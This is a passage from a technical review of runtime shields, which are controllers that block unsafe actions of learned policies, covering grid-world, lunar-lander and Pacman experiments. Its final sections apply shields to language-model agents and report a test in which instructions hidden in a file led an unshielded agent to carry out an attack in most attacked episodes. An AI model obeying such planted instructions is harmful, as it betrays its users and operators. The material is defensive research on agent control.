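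They tested three methods on a simulated car on a two-dimensional grid, with a time limit of 60 seconds. The baseline stores k + 1 positions, the direct method stores k, and the last method works through the limits in order:

| Grid size and number of limits | Baseline | Direct | In order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40, three limits | 39.7 s | 1.9 s | 1.4 s |
| 20 × 20, five limits, stricter snap | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.5 s |
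| 20 × 20, five limits, stricter speed and acceleration | 46.5 s | 5.4 s | 6.5 s |
| 540 × 120, four limits | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s |

(Snap is the rate at which jerk changes.) Solving the limits in order helps when the early ones rule out many candidates. On the largest grid in the table, they removed almost 90% of the candidates before the later rounds. In the third row, they removed none at first, and the extra rounds made the method slightly slower than the direct one.

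In simulated drives towards a wall and around an obstacle, shields with more limits kept the car away from high speeds and sharp turns, but the car took longer to arrive. The delay comes from the shield acting early, so limits stricter than the passengers need slow down every trip.

### Filters that slow down in advance

Control engineers deal with abrupt corrections by other means as well. Cano and colleagues relate their work to safety filters, which do the same job as shields but usually rely on a continuous model of the system and often solve an optimisation problem while it runs. Many of these filters use a control barrier function, a number h that measures how much safety margin is left. The filter requires

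dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive constant. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small. Among the inputs that meet this condition, the filter typically picks the one closest to the policy's choice.

For the car, let h be the number of cells left before cell 16, and let each step use up at most half of them. The car's moves are then 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 0, and it stops at cell 15. The filter first acts at cell 12, and it slows the car down in stages without any explicit limit on acceleration. But it never lets the car reach cell 16, which is safe, so it interferes more than the original requirement makes necessary.

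The constant α plays a similar role to the threshold δ in TempestPy, where a lower value also makes the shield act further from the danger. Both are easy to adjust, but neither guarantees a particular level of comfort. The barrier condition still let the car slow from four cells per step to two, which the limit on speed changes would have forbidden.

If a sudden stop could injure someone, the limit belongs in the specification, where solving the game can guarantee it. If sudden stops are only unpleasant, a filter or a penalty for harsh corrections may be enough and avoids the extra memory. Cano and colleagues leave to future work a quantitative shield that weighs its interference against the remaining safety margin.

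## Enforcing progress on a learned policy

A safety shield can wait to intervene until the policy proposes an action after which the environment could force a violation, which is the test Alshiekh and colleagues use. Under the requirement "return to the dock again and again", no action meets this test. While a learned policy keeps the robot waiting in the hall, the dock remains one move away, so the shield can always delay by another move, and a shield that intervened only when it had to would never intervene.

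### No moment that requires intervention

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined liveness properties by this lasting possibility of success.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of infinite runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A shield can therefore enforce the safety part as usual, by blocking unsafe actions, and needs a new method only for the liveness part. For the robot, the liveness part requires docking infinitely often and eventually no longer visiting the lab. No single wait or trip to the lab violates either requirement.

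A shield with a fixed deadline of, say, ten hall visits would leave the policy alone for ten visits and then take over completely. *Follow the STARs* describes a more gradual method, Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs), which makes docking a little more likely each time the robot fails to dock.

Progress can also fail because the environment breaks an assumption the goal depends on. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles this by repairing the specification during the run so that the liveness goals remain achievable. STARs keeps the specification and changes the policy's choices.

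### Counters that adjust the probabilities

STARs is a post-shield for policies that assign a probability to each action. Before the run, a program computes a winning strategy template from the game graph. This computation requires the possible moves, but not their probabilities, their rewards or any knowledge of how the policy works. During the run, the shield reads the policy's action probabilities, adjusts them and draws an action from the result, without changing the policy itself.

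The shield keeps two kinds of counter:

- For each co-live edge, it counts how often the robot has taken the edge since the run began.
- For each live group, it counts how often the robot has left one of the group's starting vertices without using the group. The count returns to zero when the robot takes an edge of the group.

A live group shares one counter across all its starting vertices. So if the robot can dock from two halls and both docking edges belong to the same group, missed chances in one hall also make docking more likely in the other.

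Let μ(a) be the probability that the nominal policy gives to action a, and let c be the current count for the edge or group that a belongs to. The shield first computes a weight w(a):

- w(a) = 0 if a is unsafe
- w(a) = μ(a) − γ·c if a is co-live
- w(a) = μ(a) + γ·c if a belongs to a live group
- w(a) = μ(a) if the template puts no condition on a

(The published definition omits the last case, but a diagram of the method includes unconstrained actions.) The enforcement parameter γ determines how strongly each count changes the policy. The shield then takes four more steps:

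1. Replace negative weights by 0.
2. Divide all weights by their sum, so that they are probabilities again.
3. Set every probability that is at most a threshold θ to 0.
4. Divide by the new sum and draw an action.

If the policy gives probability 1 to an unsafe action, removing that action leaves no weight on the others, so Anand and colleagues first add a small amount to every action's probability. At a vertex with k actions, the threshold θ must be smaller than 1/k. Otherwise the third step could remove every action, as it would with four equally likely actions and θ = 0.25.

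### One decision in the hall

Suppose the shield enforces the robot's earlier template, which has one condition of each kind. The robot has been to the lab once and has passed up three chances to dock since it last docked. Let γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05.

| Action | Condition and count | Nominal probability | Weight | After scaling | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | none | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.609 | 0.636 |
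| dock | live group, 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.348 | 0.364 |
| lab | co-live, 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.043 | 0 |
| stairs | unsafe | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 1.15, so scaling reduces the lab's weight from 0.05 to 0.043. This is below the threshold, so the shield removes the lab. Waiting and docking then share all the probability in the ratio 0.70 to 0.40.

Anand and colleagues measure the change with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Here it is 0.264, because the shield has moved that much probability to the dock, with 0.05 coming from the stairs, 0.15 from the lab and 0.064 from waiting.

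If the robot waits again, the live count rises to 4 and the probability of docking to 0.417. If it docks, the count returns to 0, and on the next hall visit the weights add up to only 0.85. The lab's share is then 0.059, just above the threshold, so the robot may go there a second time. After that trip, the lab's weight is negative and the lab is permanently removed from the robot's options.

The method increases the weights of all edges in a live group by the same amount, which can weaken the policy's preferences among them. Suppose the robot has two docks and the policy chooses the first with probability 0.18 and the second with 0.02. After ten missed chances with γ = 0.1, the weights are 1.18 and 1.02. The shielded robot now chooses between the docks almost evenly, although the policy preferred the first by nine to one.

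### Why the robot must eventually dock

Without the threshold, a robot that kept missing the dock would become ever more likely to go there, but an endless series of waits would still be possible. The threshold rules it out. After c missed chances, an action outside the live group has a probability of at most 1/(1 + γc), and the shield removes it once this value is no higher than θ. As Anand and colleagues calculate, the count therefore can't exceed

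(1/θ − 1)/γ,

or 1 if that is larger. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, the limit is 190 missed chances. The robot will almost never come close to it. With the nominal policy from the table, once the lab has dropped out, even fourteen misses in a row have a probability below one in ten thousand.

The template sets no deadline for docking, but the shield does, because any set-valued strategy that wins on all its plays must set one. The operator can change this deadline by adjusting γ or θ, without computing a new template.

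The shield eventually removes co-live edges because it subtracts a fixed amount γ from an edge's probability after each use. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the robot can take such an edge only about 1/γ times. The weighted controller of Phalakarn and colleagues has no such limit because its weights never reach zero.

These arguments give the correctness theorem. From any vertex in the winning region, every run of the shielded policy follows the template. If the template was computed by treating all randomness as adversarial, every run also satisfies the specification. With the templates of Phalakarn and colleagues, which take chance into account, the specification holds with probability one. The theorem does not apply when the robot starts outside the winning region, for example on the stairs.

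The theorem also assumes a fixed γ, but one of the method's main advantages is that an operator can change γ during the run. For example, a robot with a low battery may need a higher γ to reach its charging station soon. The theorem's conclusion still holds as long as γ stays above some fixed positive value. If the operator halved γ after every missed chance, the added weight γ·c would shrink towards zero, and a policy that hardly ever docks could wait forever.

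### What counts as little interference

A minimally interfering safety shield never changes a policy that is already safe, but STARs can change a policy that already meets its progress requirement. For example, a policy that always waits twenty times and then docks meets the docking requirement without help. The shield still starts shifting probability towards the dock after the first wait, because it can't distinguish this policy from one that will wait forever. Anand and colleagues therefore define minimal interference by how far the shielded policy departs from the nominal one, and prove that a suitable choice of γ and θ keeps the departure small.

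The first guarantee concerns finite histories. For any length l and tolerance ε > 0, there are γ and θ such that every history of length l that can still lead to success keeps at least its nominal probability minus ε. This holds because no count can exceed l within l moves, so each weight changes by at most γ·l, and a small enough γ makes the combined effect of these changes negligible.

The right γ unavoidably depends on l. A policy that nearly always waits is likely to wait a thousand times in a row, but a shield with a deadline of 190 never allows this. A γ that preserves the policy's behaviour over a hundred moves may change it greatly over ten thousand.

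The guarantee holds only for histories that avoid unsafe edges, so the published theorem is slightly too broad. It covers every history that can begin a successful run, and its proof assumes that no such history contains an unsafe edge. But a robot that takes the unsafe stairs may return to the hall by luck and then dock forever. The shielded policy can't produce that history, however small γ is, although the nominal policy can.

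A second guarantee covers the whole infinite run. At each step, the shield incurs a penalty equal to the total variation distance between the two policies, multiplied by a factor that may depend on the history, so a designer can penalize changes more in some situations than in others. For any ε > 0, the designer can choose γ and θ to keep the expected long-run average penalty below ε, but only if the template has no unsafe or co-live edges.

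The robot's full template shows why the condition is necessary. On every hall visit, the nominal policy assigns probability 0.05 to the stairs and 0.15 to the lab. The shield always removes the stairs and eventually removes the lab too, so from then on the distance in the hall is at least 0.20 for every γ.

The proof bounds the average cost by the sum of a term proportional to θ and a term proportional to γ. The γ term is divided by the square of the smallest probability with which the nominal policy makes the required progress by itself. For a policy that docks once in a thousand hall visits, this divisor is one millionth, so the bound is useful only if γ is extremely small.

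### Keeping the reward

A designer usually cares more about lost reward than about changed probabilities. Anand and colleagues consider two ways to add up rewards, each with different conditions.

A discounted total depends mainly on rewards early in the run, so the guarantee for finite histories carries over. If the controller can win from every state, suitable parameters bring the discounted reward of the shielded policy as close as desired to that of the nominal one. An operator can also start with a very low γ, while rewards carry the most weight, and raise it later, because docking infinitely often doesn't depend on how the run begins.

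The average reward gives equal weight to every part of the run, so the robot has to be able to return to its rewards after each docking. For a Büchi objective, the guarantee requires that the controller can win from every state and that every state can be reached from every other, so that they form a single strongly connected component. Suppose instead that the robot earns its reward in a laboratory wing whose only exit is a one-way door, and the dock is outside. The nominal policy stays in the wing forever, but the shielded robot eventually leaves to dock and can't come back, so its average reward falls to zero even with a tiny γ.

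Parity objectives also require that, from every state with an odd priority, the controller can reach a higher even priority within the same component. If a graph has several suitable components, the shield can't direct the robot to the most rewarding one, because it has no access to the rewards.

In these regions, a policy that gives every action a fixed positive probability meets the requirement with probability one, even without a shield. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the required visits are extremely rare in practice. Here the shield makes progress more frequent and limits how long the robot can go without it.

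### Less interference means rarer progress

Take a policy that waits in the hall almost every time, docks by itself once in a million visits and earns a reward of 1 for each wait. The template contains only the live group for docking, and θ is 0.0001. After c missed chances, the shielded robot docks with a probability of about γc/(1 + γc). From this, one can calculate how the robot behaves on average:

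| γ | Waits between dockings | Average distance from the nominal policy in the hall | Average reward, dock next door | Average reward, 20-move trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 12.9 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| 0.001 | 40.0 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

A trip to the dock and back takes two moves in the fourth column and twenty in the last, with no choices on the way.

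For this policy, the distance in the third column is also the share of hall visits on which the robot docks. The policy almost never docks by itself, so the shield has to supply all the probability of docking, and the distance measures how much it supplies. An operator therefore can't make interference rare and dockings frequent at the same time. The conflict is milder for a policy that already docks often.

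For small values of γ, dividing γ by ten makes dockings about three times rarer, but it makes the longest possible delay ten times longer, because that delay is proportional to 1/γ. A designer who needs a firm limit on the delay should therefore choose γ and θ from the formula for the largest count rather than from the average.

The limit is much weaker when several live groups lie between the robot and its goal. The robot may use up the permitted delay of one group each time it makes progress in another, so the delays multiply. With a limit of 190 missed chances and three groups in a row, the proof only guarantees a visit within on the order of 190³ moves, or about seven million. Anand and colleagues prove that if the template treats randomness as hostile, then for any visit frequency up to one divided by the number of states, some γ and θ guarantee at least that frequency. If the template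 relies on chance, the frequency also depends on the actual probabilities.

### Tests in grid worlds

Anand and colleagues implemented STARs in a tool called MARG and tested it on 383 random square grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. Each grid had walls, a reward region and a goal region that the robot had to visit infinitely often. The two regions were close together in 194 grids and far apart in the other 189. The nominal policy maximised the average reward and ignored the goal. For each grid, the tool ran the shielded robot for 100,000 steps from a random starting position and recorded its average reward and visits to the goal.

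As γ rose from 0.001 to 1, the robot visited the goal more often and its reward fell further below the maximum. Both effects were stronger in the grids where the regions were far apart. The two reward columns in the table above would suggest this pattern, since each visit to a distant goal takes more steps without reward.

The comparison method, ApplyNaive, makes the nominal policy more random without favouring any direction. It achieved a similar average reward to STARs but visited the goal much less often. Adding more randomness couldn't raise the visit frequency above a very low level, because the robot wandered around the whole grid and reached the goal only by accident. STARs could reach much higher frequencies by giving up reward.

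ApplyNaive is easy to beat because it ignores the goal's position. A stricter comparison would send the robot to the goal by the shortest route at fixed intervals and follow the nominal policy the rest of the time. The reported averages for each level of closeness to the maximum reward also include only the grids where the robot reached that level, so the averages for the strictest levels leave out grids where the shield greatly reduced the reward.

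Anand and colleagues did not compare STARs with the closest rival shields because the tools for them were unavailable. They say the nearest earlier method for liveness uses a fixed level of enforcement, doesn't use the policy's probabilities and can't adapt to a new specification during the run. The experiments therefore show that STARs directs a policy better than random exploration does, but not whether it gives up less reward than another liveness shield would.

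### Larger models and a lunar lander

Anand and colleagues tested how large a model the method can handle using Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook soup together. The shield had to ensure that the agents kept producing soups that met additional recipe requirements. The game graph had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, depending on the size of the kitchen. Computing a shield for graphs of this size took about an hour, but the program does this only once, before the run. The graphs listed every state separately, so grouping similar states might let the method handle larger kitchens.

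The lunar lander is harder because the shield's model of it is wrong. The simulated craft has a continuous state with eight dimensions, including its speed and angle. Anand and colleagues trained a policy for 50,000 steps to land safely anywhere, then placed a landing pad at a random position. They computed the shield on a 60 × 60 grid that records only the craft's position, and assumed that each thruster command moves the craft by one cell. They also tested a safety shield that prevented the craft from leaving the area or landing outside the pad, but didn't steer it towards the pad.

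| Shield | Landings on the pad in 200 runs | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of enforcing progress. Blocking landings outside the pad tripled the success rate, but the craft took longer because it still had to find the pad by itself. The step counts cover only successful landings, 21 for the unshielded policy and 174 for STARs, so comparing them requires some caution.

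The 87% is an experimental result for a well-chosen γ, and no theorem guarantees it. A thruster command can leave the craft in the same cell or carry it past several, so a run of the lander need not be a run of the grid game. In the experiment, 26 of the 200 runs failed to end on the pad. The shield probably worked as well as it did because the general direction given by the grid is correct and the shield only shifts the policy's probabilities. The skill of landing without a crash still comes from the trained policy, since the grid doesn't represent it.

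## Checking a permissive controller when the model may be wrong

A proof that a template or shield is correct applies only to the game graph. If the graph leaves out something the physical robot can do, the robot can follow a correct template and still end up in the pit.

### A slip that the graph leaves out

In the example, a robot in the lab can only go back to the hall. Suppose the lab floor is sometimes wet, and a robot leaving the lab may slide onto the stairs. In the corrected graph, the environment moves at L and chooses between H and S.

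The safety algorithm again removes the stairs first. It then removes the lab, because the environment can send the robot from there to the stairs and then into the pit. The winning region shrinks from {D, H, L} to {D, H}, and H→L becomes an unsafe edge. Of the 683 ten-move routes counted at the start, only 89 avoid the lab.

The old template permitted all 683. If the robot slips on 1% of its trips and half of the slips end in the pit, it has a 39% chance of falling at some point in 100 trips. "Always go to the dock" never enters the lab, so the missing edge doesn't affect it. The missing edge does affect a minimally interfering shield, because the shield permits every action that the model doesn't show to be dangerous, and a policy that earns its reward in the lab will use that permission at nearly every opportunity.

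A narrow controller isn't always safer, though. If the wet patch is on the ramp between hall and dock, "always go to the dock" crosses it every second move, more often than any other controller. The risk depends on which moves a controller makes and how often, so permitting many moves does no harm by itself. A template also makes the correction easy once someone has noticed the slip. An engineer can mark H→L as unsafe and keep the rest of the template, since the live group {H→D} still has a usable edge.

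The guarantee can fail if the graph omits a move that the environment can make or includes one that the robot can't make, for example because an actuator is broken. The opposite errors only reduce the controller's freedom. For models built from logs, Baheri and Wei (2026) state in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* that adding a possible outcome of an action is always safe, but omitting one breaks the guarantee.

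Checking against the old graph will not reveal the slip. A monitor that compares each observed move with the graph will report the first slip. This may be too late for that robot, but it still protects the next one.

### Probabilities that come from data

Treating the slip as the environment's choice puts the lab permanently off limits, even if only one trip in a million goes wrong. Pranger and Könighofer describe replacing probabilities with adversarial choices as the way to get worst-case guarantees. A designer who can accept some risk needs an estimate of the slip probability, and that estimate may be wrong.

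*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a robust Markov decision process, a model that gives each action a set of plausible probabilities for its outcomes instead of a single value for each outcome. The policy picks the actions, and an adversary picks the probabilities from these sets. The shield has to keep the probability of violating a safety requirement below a limit p, whatever the adversary picks.

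It does this with a risk budget that starts at p. Before each action, the policy assigns a budget v(t) to every possible next state t, and the shield permits the action if

max Σ q(t)·v(t) ≤ y,

where y is the current budget and the maximum runs over all plausible probabilities q. No v(t) may be lower than the worst-case risk that remains at t under the safest behaviour, so the pit always gets 1. If the policy chooses its action at random, the condition applies to the average over its choices.

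Suppose the robot has made 100 trips to the lab without a slip. The 95% confidence interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use for a single probability then reaches up to 3.6%. If every slip counts as a violation and the budget is 0.05, one trip leaves a budget of 0.014, too little for a second trip. More data buys more trips:

| Trips observed without a slip | Upper limit for the slip probability | Further trips permitted |
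|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 13 |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 139 |

(The robot may use the rest of the budget on one more trip if it takes that trip with a low enough probability.) A shield that used the observed slip frequency, which is zero, would permit unlimited trips in every row.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy obeying the shield is safe for all the plausible probabilities. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, for every safe policy there is one that obeys the shield and earns almost the same reward. The certificates of Baier and colleagues exclude some safe strategies because they fix the division of risk between locations before the run, whereas under the shield the policy can change that division at every step. The guarantee holds for the real system only at the confidence level of the estimates from the data, which was 95%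 in the experiments.

Data alone can't show that a transition is impossible, so designers usually assume that every real transition has at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, the same confidence interval rules out a slip after 368 trips without one. With a minimum of 0.1%, it takes about ten times as many trips. If slips do occur but are rarer than the assumed minimum, the model is again missing an edge.

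The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game. With few samples, a shield built as if the estimated probabilities were exact often missed the required safety level, while the robust shields met it throughout. But with too few samples, the program couldn't construct a robust shield for the slippery version of Pacman, because no policy was safe enough under the worst plausible probabilities. As the number of samples grew, the rewards approached those obtained with a shield built from the true probabilities. Each evaluation ran only 15 episodes, which is too few to distinguish 99% safety from 95%, so the evidence for safety at that level comes mainly from the proof.

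### Learning the shield during training

The robust shield needs a simulator that can try every action in every state beforehand. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a shield while the policy is still learning. It trains two policies at once. The task policy collects reward, and the backup policy minimises the probability of ever violating the safety requirement. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the risk of taking it once and following the backup policy from then on. If the estimated risk is below a limit εₜ for step t, the shield allows the action; otherwise the backup policy chooses one.

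The per-step limits must add up to at most ε, the risk allowed for the whole run. With ε = 0.05 and 100 steps, each limit could be 0.0005. A fixed threshold per action, as in TempestPy, does not cap the total risk this way.

RECREG has an exact mode for known transition probabilities, a model-based mode that estimates them from visit counts, and a model-free mode that estimates the risk directly. The main theorem states that the shielded policy violates the requirement with probability at most ε if the per-step limits add up to ε and the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε. This bound is too low, because the two risks can add up. Suppose ε is 0.05, and the robot must first cross a ramp where even the backup policy falls with probability 0.04. The task policy then takes a risk of just under 0.0005 on each of 100 steps. The shield permits this, but the total risk is nearly 0.09. An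 engineer can correct the bound by subtracting the starting risk from ε before dividing the rest among the steps.

The learning modes also need a lot of data. In the model-based mode, the required number of visits to each state and action grows with (H/ε′)², where H is the number of steps within which a danger must appear and ε′ is smaller than the limit for one step. For H = 10 and a limit of 0.0005, this factor alone exceeds 400 million. In the model-free mode, the estimates eventually become correct if the program keeps trying every action, including the dangerous ones. A robot that doesn't know about the pit at the start learns about it by falling in, so this training should be done in a simulator.

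The results for a small Pacman game, where the required safety probability was 0.99, show what the missing knowledge costs:

| Method | Safety probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| RECREG, exact | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| RECREG, model-based | 0.984 | 0.063 |
| RECREG, model-free | 0.894 | 0.912 |
| ordinary learning, no shield | 0.396 | 0.989 |

Goodall and Belardinelli write that both learning modes reached the desired safety in almost all cases. In their result tables, each mode's average safety probability is below the required level in four of nine tasks, usually by one or two percentage points. The model-free result for Pacman is the worst of these.

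They also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, a method that divides a risk budget among the next states, much as the robust shield does. ProbShield is less restrictive in theory but earned less reward in all four tasks, since the policy has to learn how to divide the risk as well as how to act. So a more permissive shield is not always better for training.

For games played from images, RECREG estimates risk with a learned simulation of the game, so its guarantee depends on the simulation's accuracy. In the submarine game Seaquest, one requirement was to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield cut the violation rate by about 86% compared with the same learning method without a shield, and the average score rose slightly.

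### What the supervisor can't observe

A shield also needs the robot's location. When a supervisor cannot observe some events, there may be no largest safe supervisor, as in the example of the robot and the washing bay. This happens because the dangers a supervisor must guard against depend on what it has permitted.

In that example, a safe supervisor either permits loading or opens the bay. If the robot can load only before it reaches the bay, neither kind can permit more without becoming unsafe, so both are maximal, and neither contains the other. If the robot unloads after each visit, the supervisor can choose again each time, so ten visits give at least 1,024 incomparable maximal supervisors.

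*Discussion on Supervisory Control by Solving Automata Equation* (2009) gives a minimal example of the same pattern. One supervisor allows only event a, another allows only event b, and their union allows the forbidden sequence ab. The merged permissions of two verified supervisors therefore need to be verified too. Two tools can also return different answers and both be correct.

*On Maximal Permissiveness in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems*, by Yin and Lafortune, gives a procedure that checks whether a supervisor is maximal, and an algorithm that computes a new one if it isn't. *On the Maximally-Permissive Range Control Problem in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems*, also by Yin and Lafortune, lets the designer choose among maximal supervisors by adding a lower bound, which is behaviour that the supervisor must permit. For example, if the robot has to be able to load samples,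 only a supervisor that permits loading qualifies. Yin and Lafortune's *A General Approach for Synthesis of Supervisors for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* constructs one transition system, called the All Inclusive Controller, that contains all safe supervisors.

A sensor that detects loading would make the choice unnecessary. The largest supervisor would then permit loading, and it would close the bay only while the robot is loaded.

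### Continuous motion and large graphs

A physical robot moves through continuous space, so the graph that models it is always an approximation. Suppose a corridor is divided into one-metre cells, and the command "forward" moves the robot 0.5 to 0.7 metres. After one command, the robot may be in the next cell or still in the same one.

For safety, the graph has to include both outcomes and let the environment choose between them. This is an over-approximation, because it contains everything the robot can do and some things it can't. The environment can keep the robot in the same cell forever, whereas the real robot leaves after at most two commands. A synthesis program will therefore report that no controller can guarantee reaching the dock.

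For progress, the graph must under-approximate the robot's movement, which means it should include only movement that the robot is certain to achieve. A graph in which every command reaches the next cell is too optimistic, because after ten commands it would place the robot ten metres along the corridor when the robot has moved only five to seven. The engineer can keep both outcomes and add an assumption that the environment doesn't hold the robot in one cell forever if the robot keeps moving forward. This assumption is sound because it follows from the distances.

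For learned policies in general, nobody has yet found a way to construct abstractions that over-approximate for safety, under-approximate for liveness, and still show how much a shield interferes. Anand and colleagues, in their work on STARs, call this a challenging direction for future work. Their lunar lander had no such abstraction, so its shield had no guarantee.

The size of the graph is the other limit. An engineer can often shrink the graph by dropping whatever has no effect on safety. In the Pacman game of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the map has 28 free cells that may each hold a coin, which allows more than a trillion combinations of coins, positions and directions. Removing the coins leaves 4,624 states. A complicated requirement makes the graph larger. In the grid world, a rule about reaching a medic soon after hitting a bomb needs an automaton with 22 states, which increases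 the number of states in the graph from 225 to 4,950.

Leaving out a feature can also void the guarantee of optimality. The optimality theorem still applies to the smaller Pacman model because Pacman's path determines which coins remain. In one version of the streaming task, the model leaves out the amount of buffered data, which depends on chance. The shield is still safe, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the best safe policy remains available.

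### Finite models of language-model agents

In 2026, researchers began to apply synthesised shields to agents built on large language models. These agents act through tool calls, for example to delete a file or book a flight. An agent's state is the entire transcript so far, which has no fixed size, so the finite model has to summarise it.

Baheri and Wei summarise the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer. In their file-system example, the facts are whether the agent is in a protected directory, may write, has confirmation, and has issued a destructive call. The actions are types of tool call, plus a halt that hands control to a human. Together these form a finite Markov decision process whose probabilities come from logs. The shield limits the probability of irreversible harm within a fixed number of calls. This limit holds for any agent behind the shield, so an operator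 can replace the language model without computing a new shield.

The approach assumes that the facts and the chosen action contain everything needed to predict the next state. Baheri and Wei test this by checking whether earlier states still improve the prediction. With all the facts included, the test found no problem in any of the 15 cases with enough data. When they removed the fact about confirmation, it found a problem in four of seven. The test can reveal that a set of facts is inadequate, but passing it doesn't prove that the set is sufficient.

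*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses strategy templates to make agents follow a written manual, such as a company's rules for booking travel. A language model translates the manual into temporal logic, and a program turns the formulas into a finite two-player game. The agent chooses a tool call, the environment chooses its outcome, and each vertex records which requirements are still open. The template marks some calls as unsafe and others as making progress. A separate solver checks the arguments of each call, such as the class of a ticket, because they can take an unlimited number of values.

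The shield blocks unsafe calls and suggests a useful next step, because agents that only get refusals tend to repeat the blocked call. Anand and colleagues counted a task as solved if the agent completed it correctly in all five runs. With the shield, the share of airline tasks that GPT-5.4 mini solved rose from 34% to 61%. Claude Haiku 4.5's share on retail tasks rose only from 23% to 26%, which is within the margin of error.

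The accuracy of MENTOR's game depends on the translation of the manual. Several language models revise the formulas until these match a set of test cases, which is evidence that the translation is right but does not prove it. Another language model labels the text that tools return. If it labels a 300 km trip as longer than 500 km, the shield moves to the wrong vertex and may permit a flight that the manual forbids.

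### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can verify a template without trusting the program that computed it. The first step is to confirm that no environment edge and no permitted controller edge leaves the winning region, and that the template has no conflicts. Without the conflict check, a template that forbids everything would pass, since it has no losing plays. The second step is to search for a losing play that satisfies the template. From some point on, such a play uses only edges that recur forever, and these edges have three properties:

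- None of them is unsafe or co-live.
- They include an edge from every live group that has a starting vertex among the vertices they visit.
- The highest priority they visit is odd.

Standard graph algorithms find such a set of edges, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. If someone had accidentally deleted the live group {H→D}, the search would find the behavior in which the robot waits in the hall forever.

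Next, the reviewer can count the permitted actions in each state. In the hall, the robot had three of four before the slip came to light and two afterwards. A state with a single permitted action deserves attention, because the controller has no alternative there if that action fails. A high count is no proof of quality, as Baheri and Wei found when they built several shields from the same 4,000 logged episodes. The logs came from a careful agent and contained no dangerous sequence:

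| How the shield treats the logs | State–action pairs forbidden | Probability of harm with a hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| estimated probabilities are exact | 0% | 1.00 |
| unseen outcomes may be harmful | 4.2% | 0.00 |
| pairs seen fewer than ten times are forbidden | 80.2% | 0.00 |

The first shield is the most permissive and offers no protection. The second forbids only about four of 96 pairs, but it depends on the engineer's list of possible outcomes, so someone has to check that list by hand. A competent agent succeeded in 99% of episodes behind each of the three shields, so testing only with competent agents would not have distinguished the shields.

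The reviewer should also measure how often the shield intervenes and compare task success with and without it, since the intervention rate is a poor guide to the effect on success. In the file-system tests, a 7-billion-parameter language model had 6.5 blocked calls per 100 executed ones, and its success rate stayed at 55.3%. A 3-billion-parameter model had 43.4 per 100, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after the shield blocked a call, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had a rate of blocked calls almost as high and never completed the task.

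Each of the seven agents tested completed 150 shielded episodes without causing harm. If n independent runs produce no failures, a reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 2% for 150 runs. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Finally, the reviewer can inject faults into the simulator while leaving the shield's graph unchanged. For the robot, the reviewer would add the slip from the lab, then a slip on the dock ramp, then a sensor that sometimes reports the wrong room, and count the falls in each case. Baheri and Wei ran a similar test by hiding malicious instructions in a file that the agent reads. In 39 attacked episodes, the 7-billion-parameter model carried out the attack 31 times without the shield and never with it. For each fault that causes harm, the engineer can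 add the missing edge to the graph and recompute the template, or fit a sensor that detects the fault in time.
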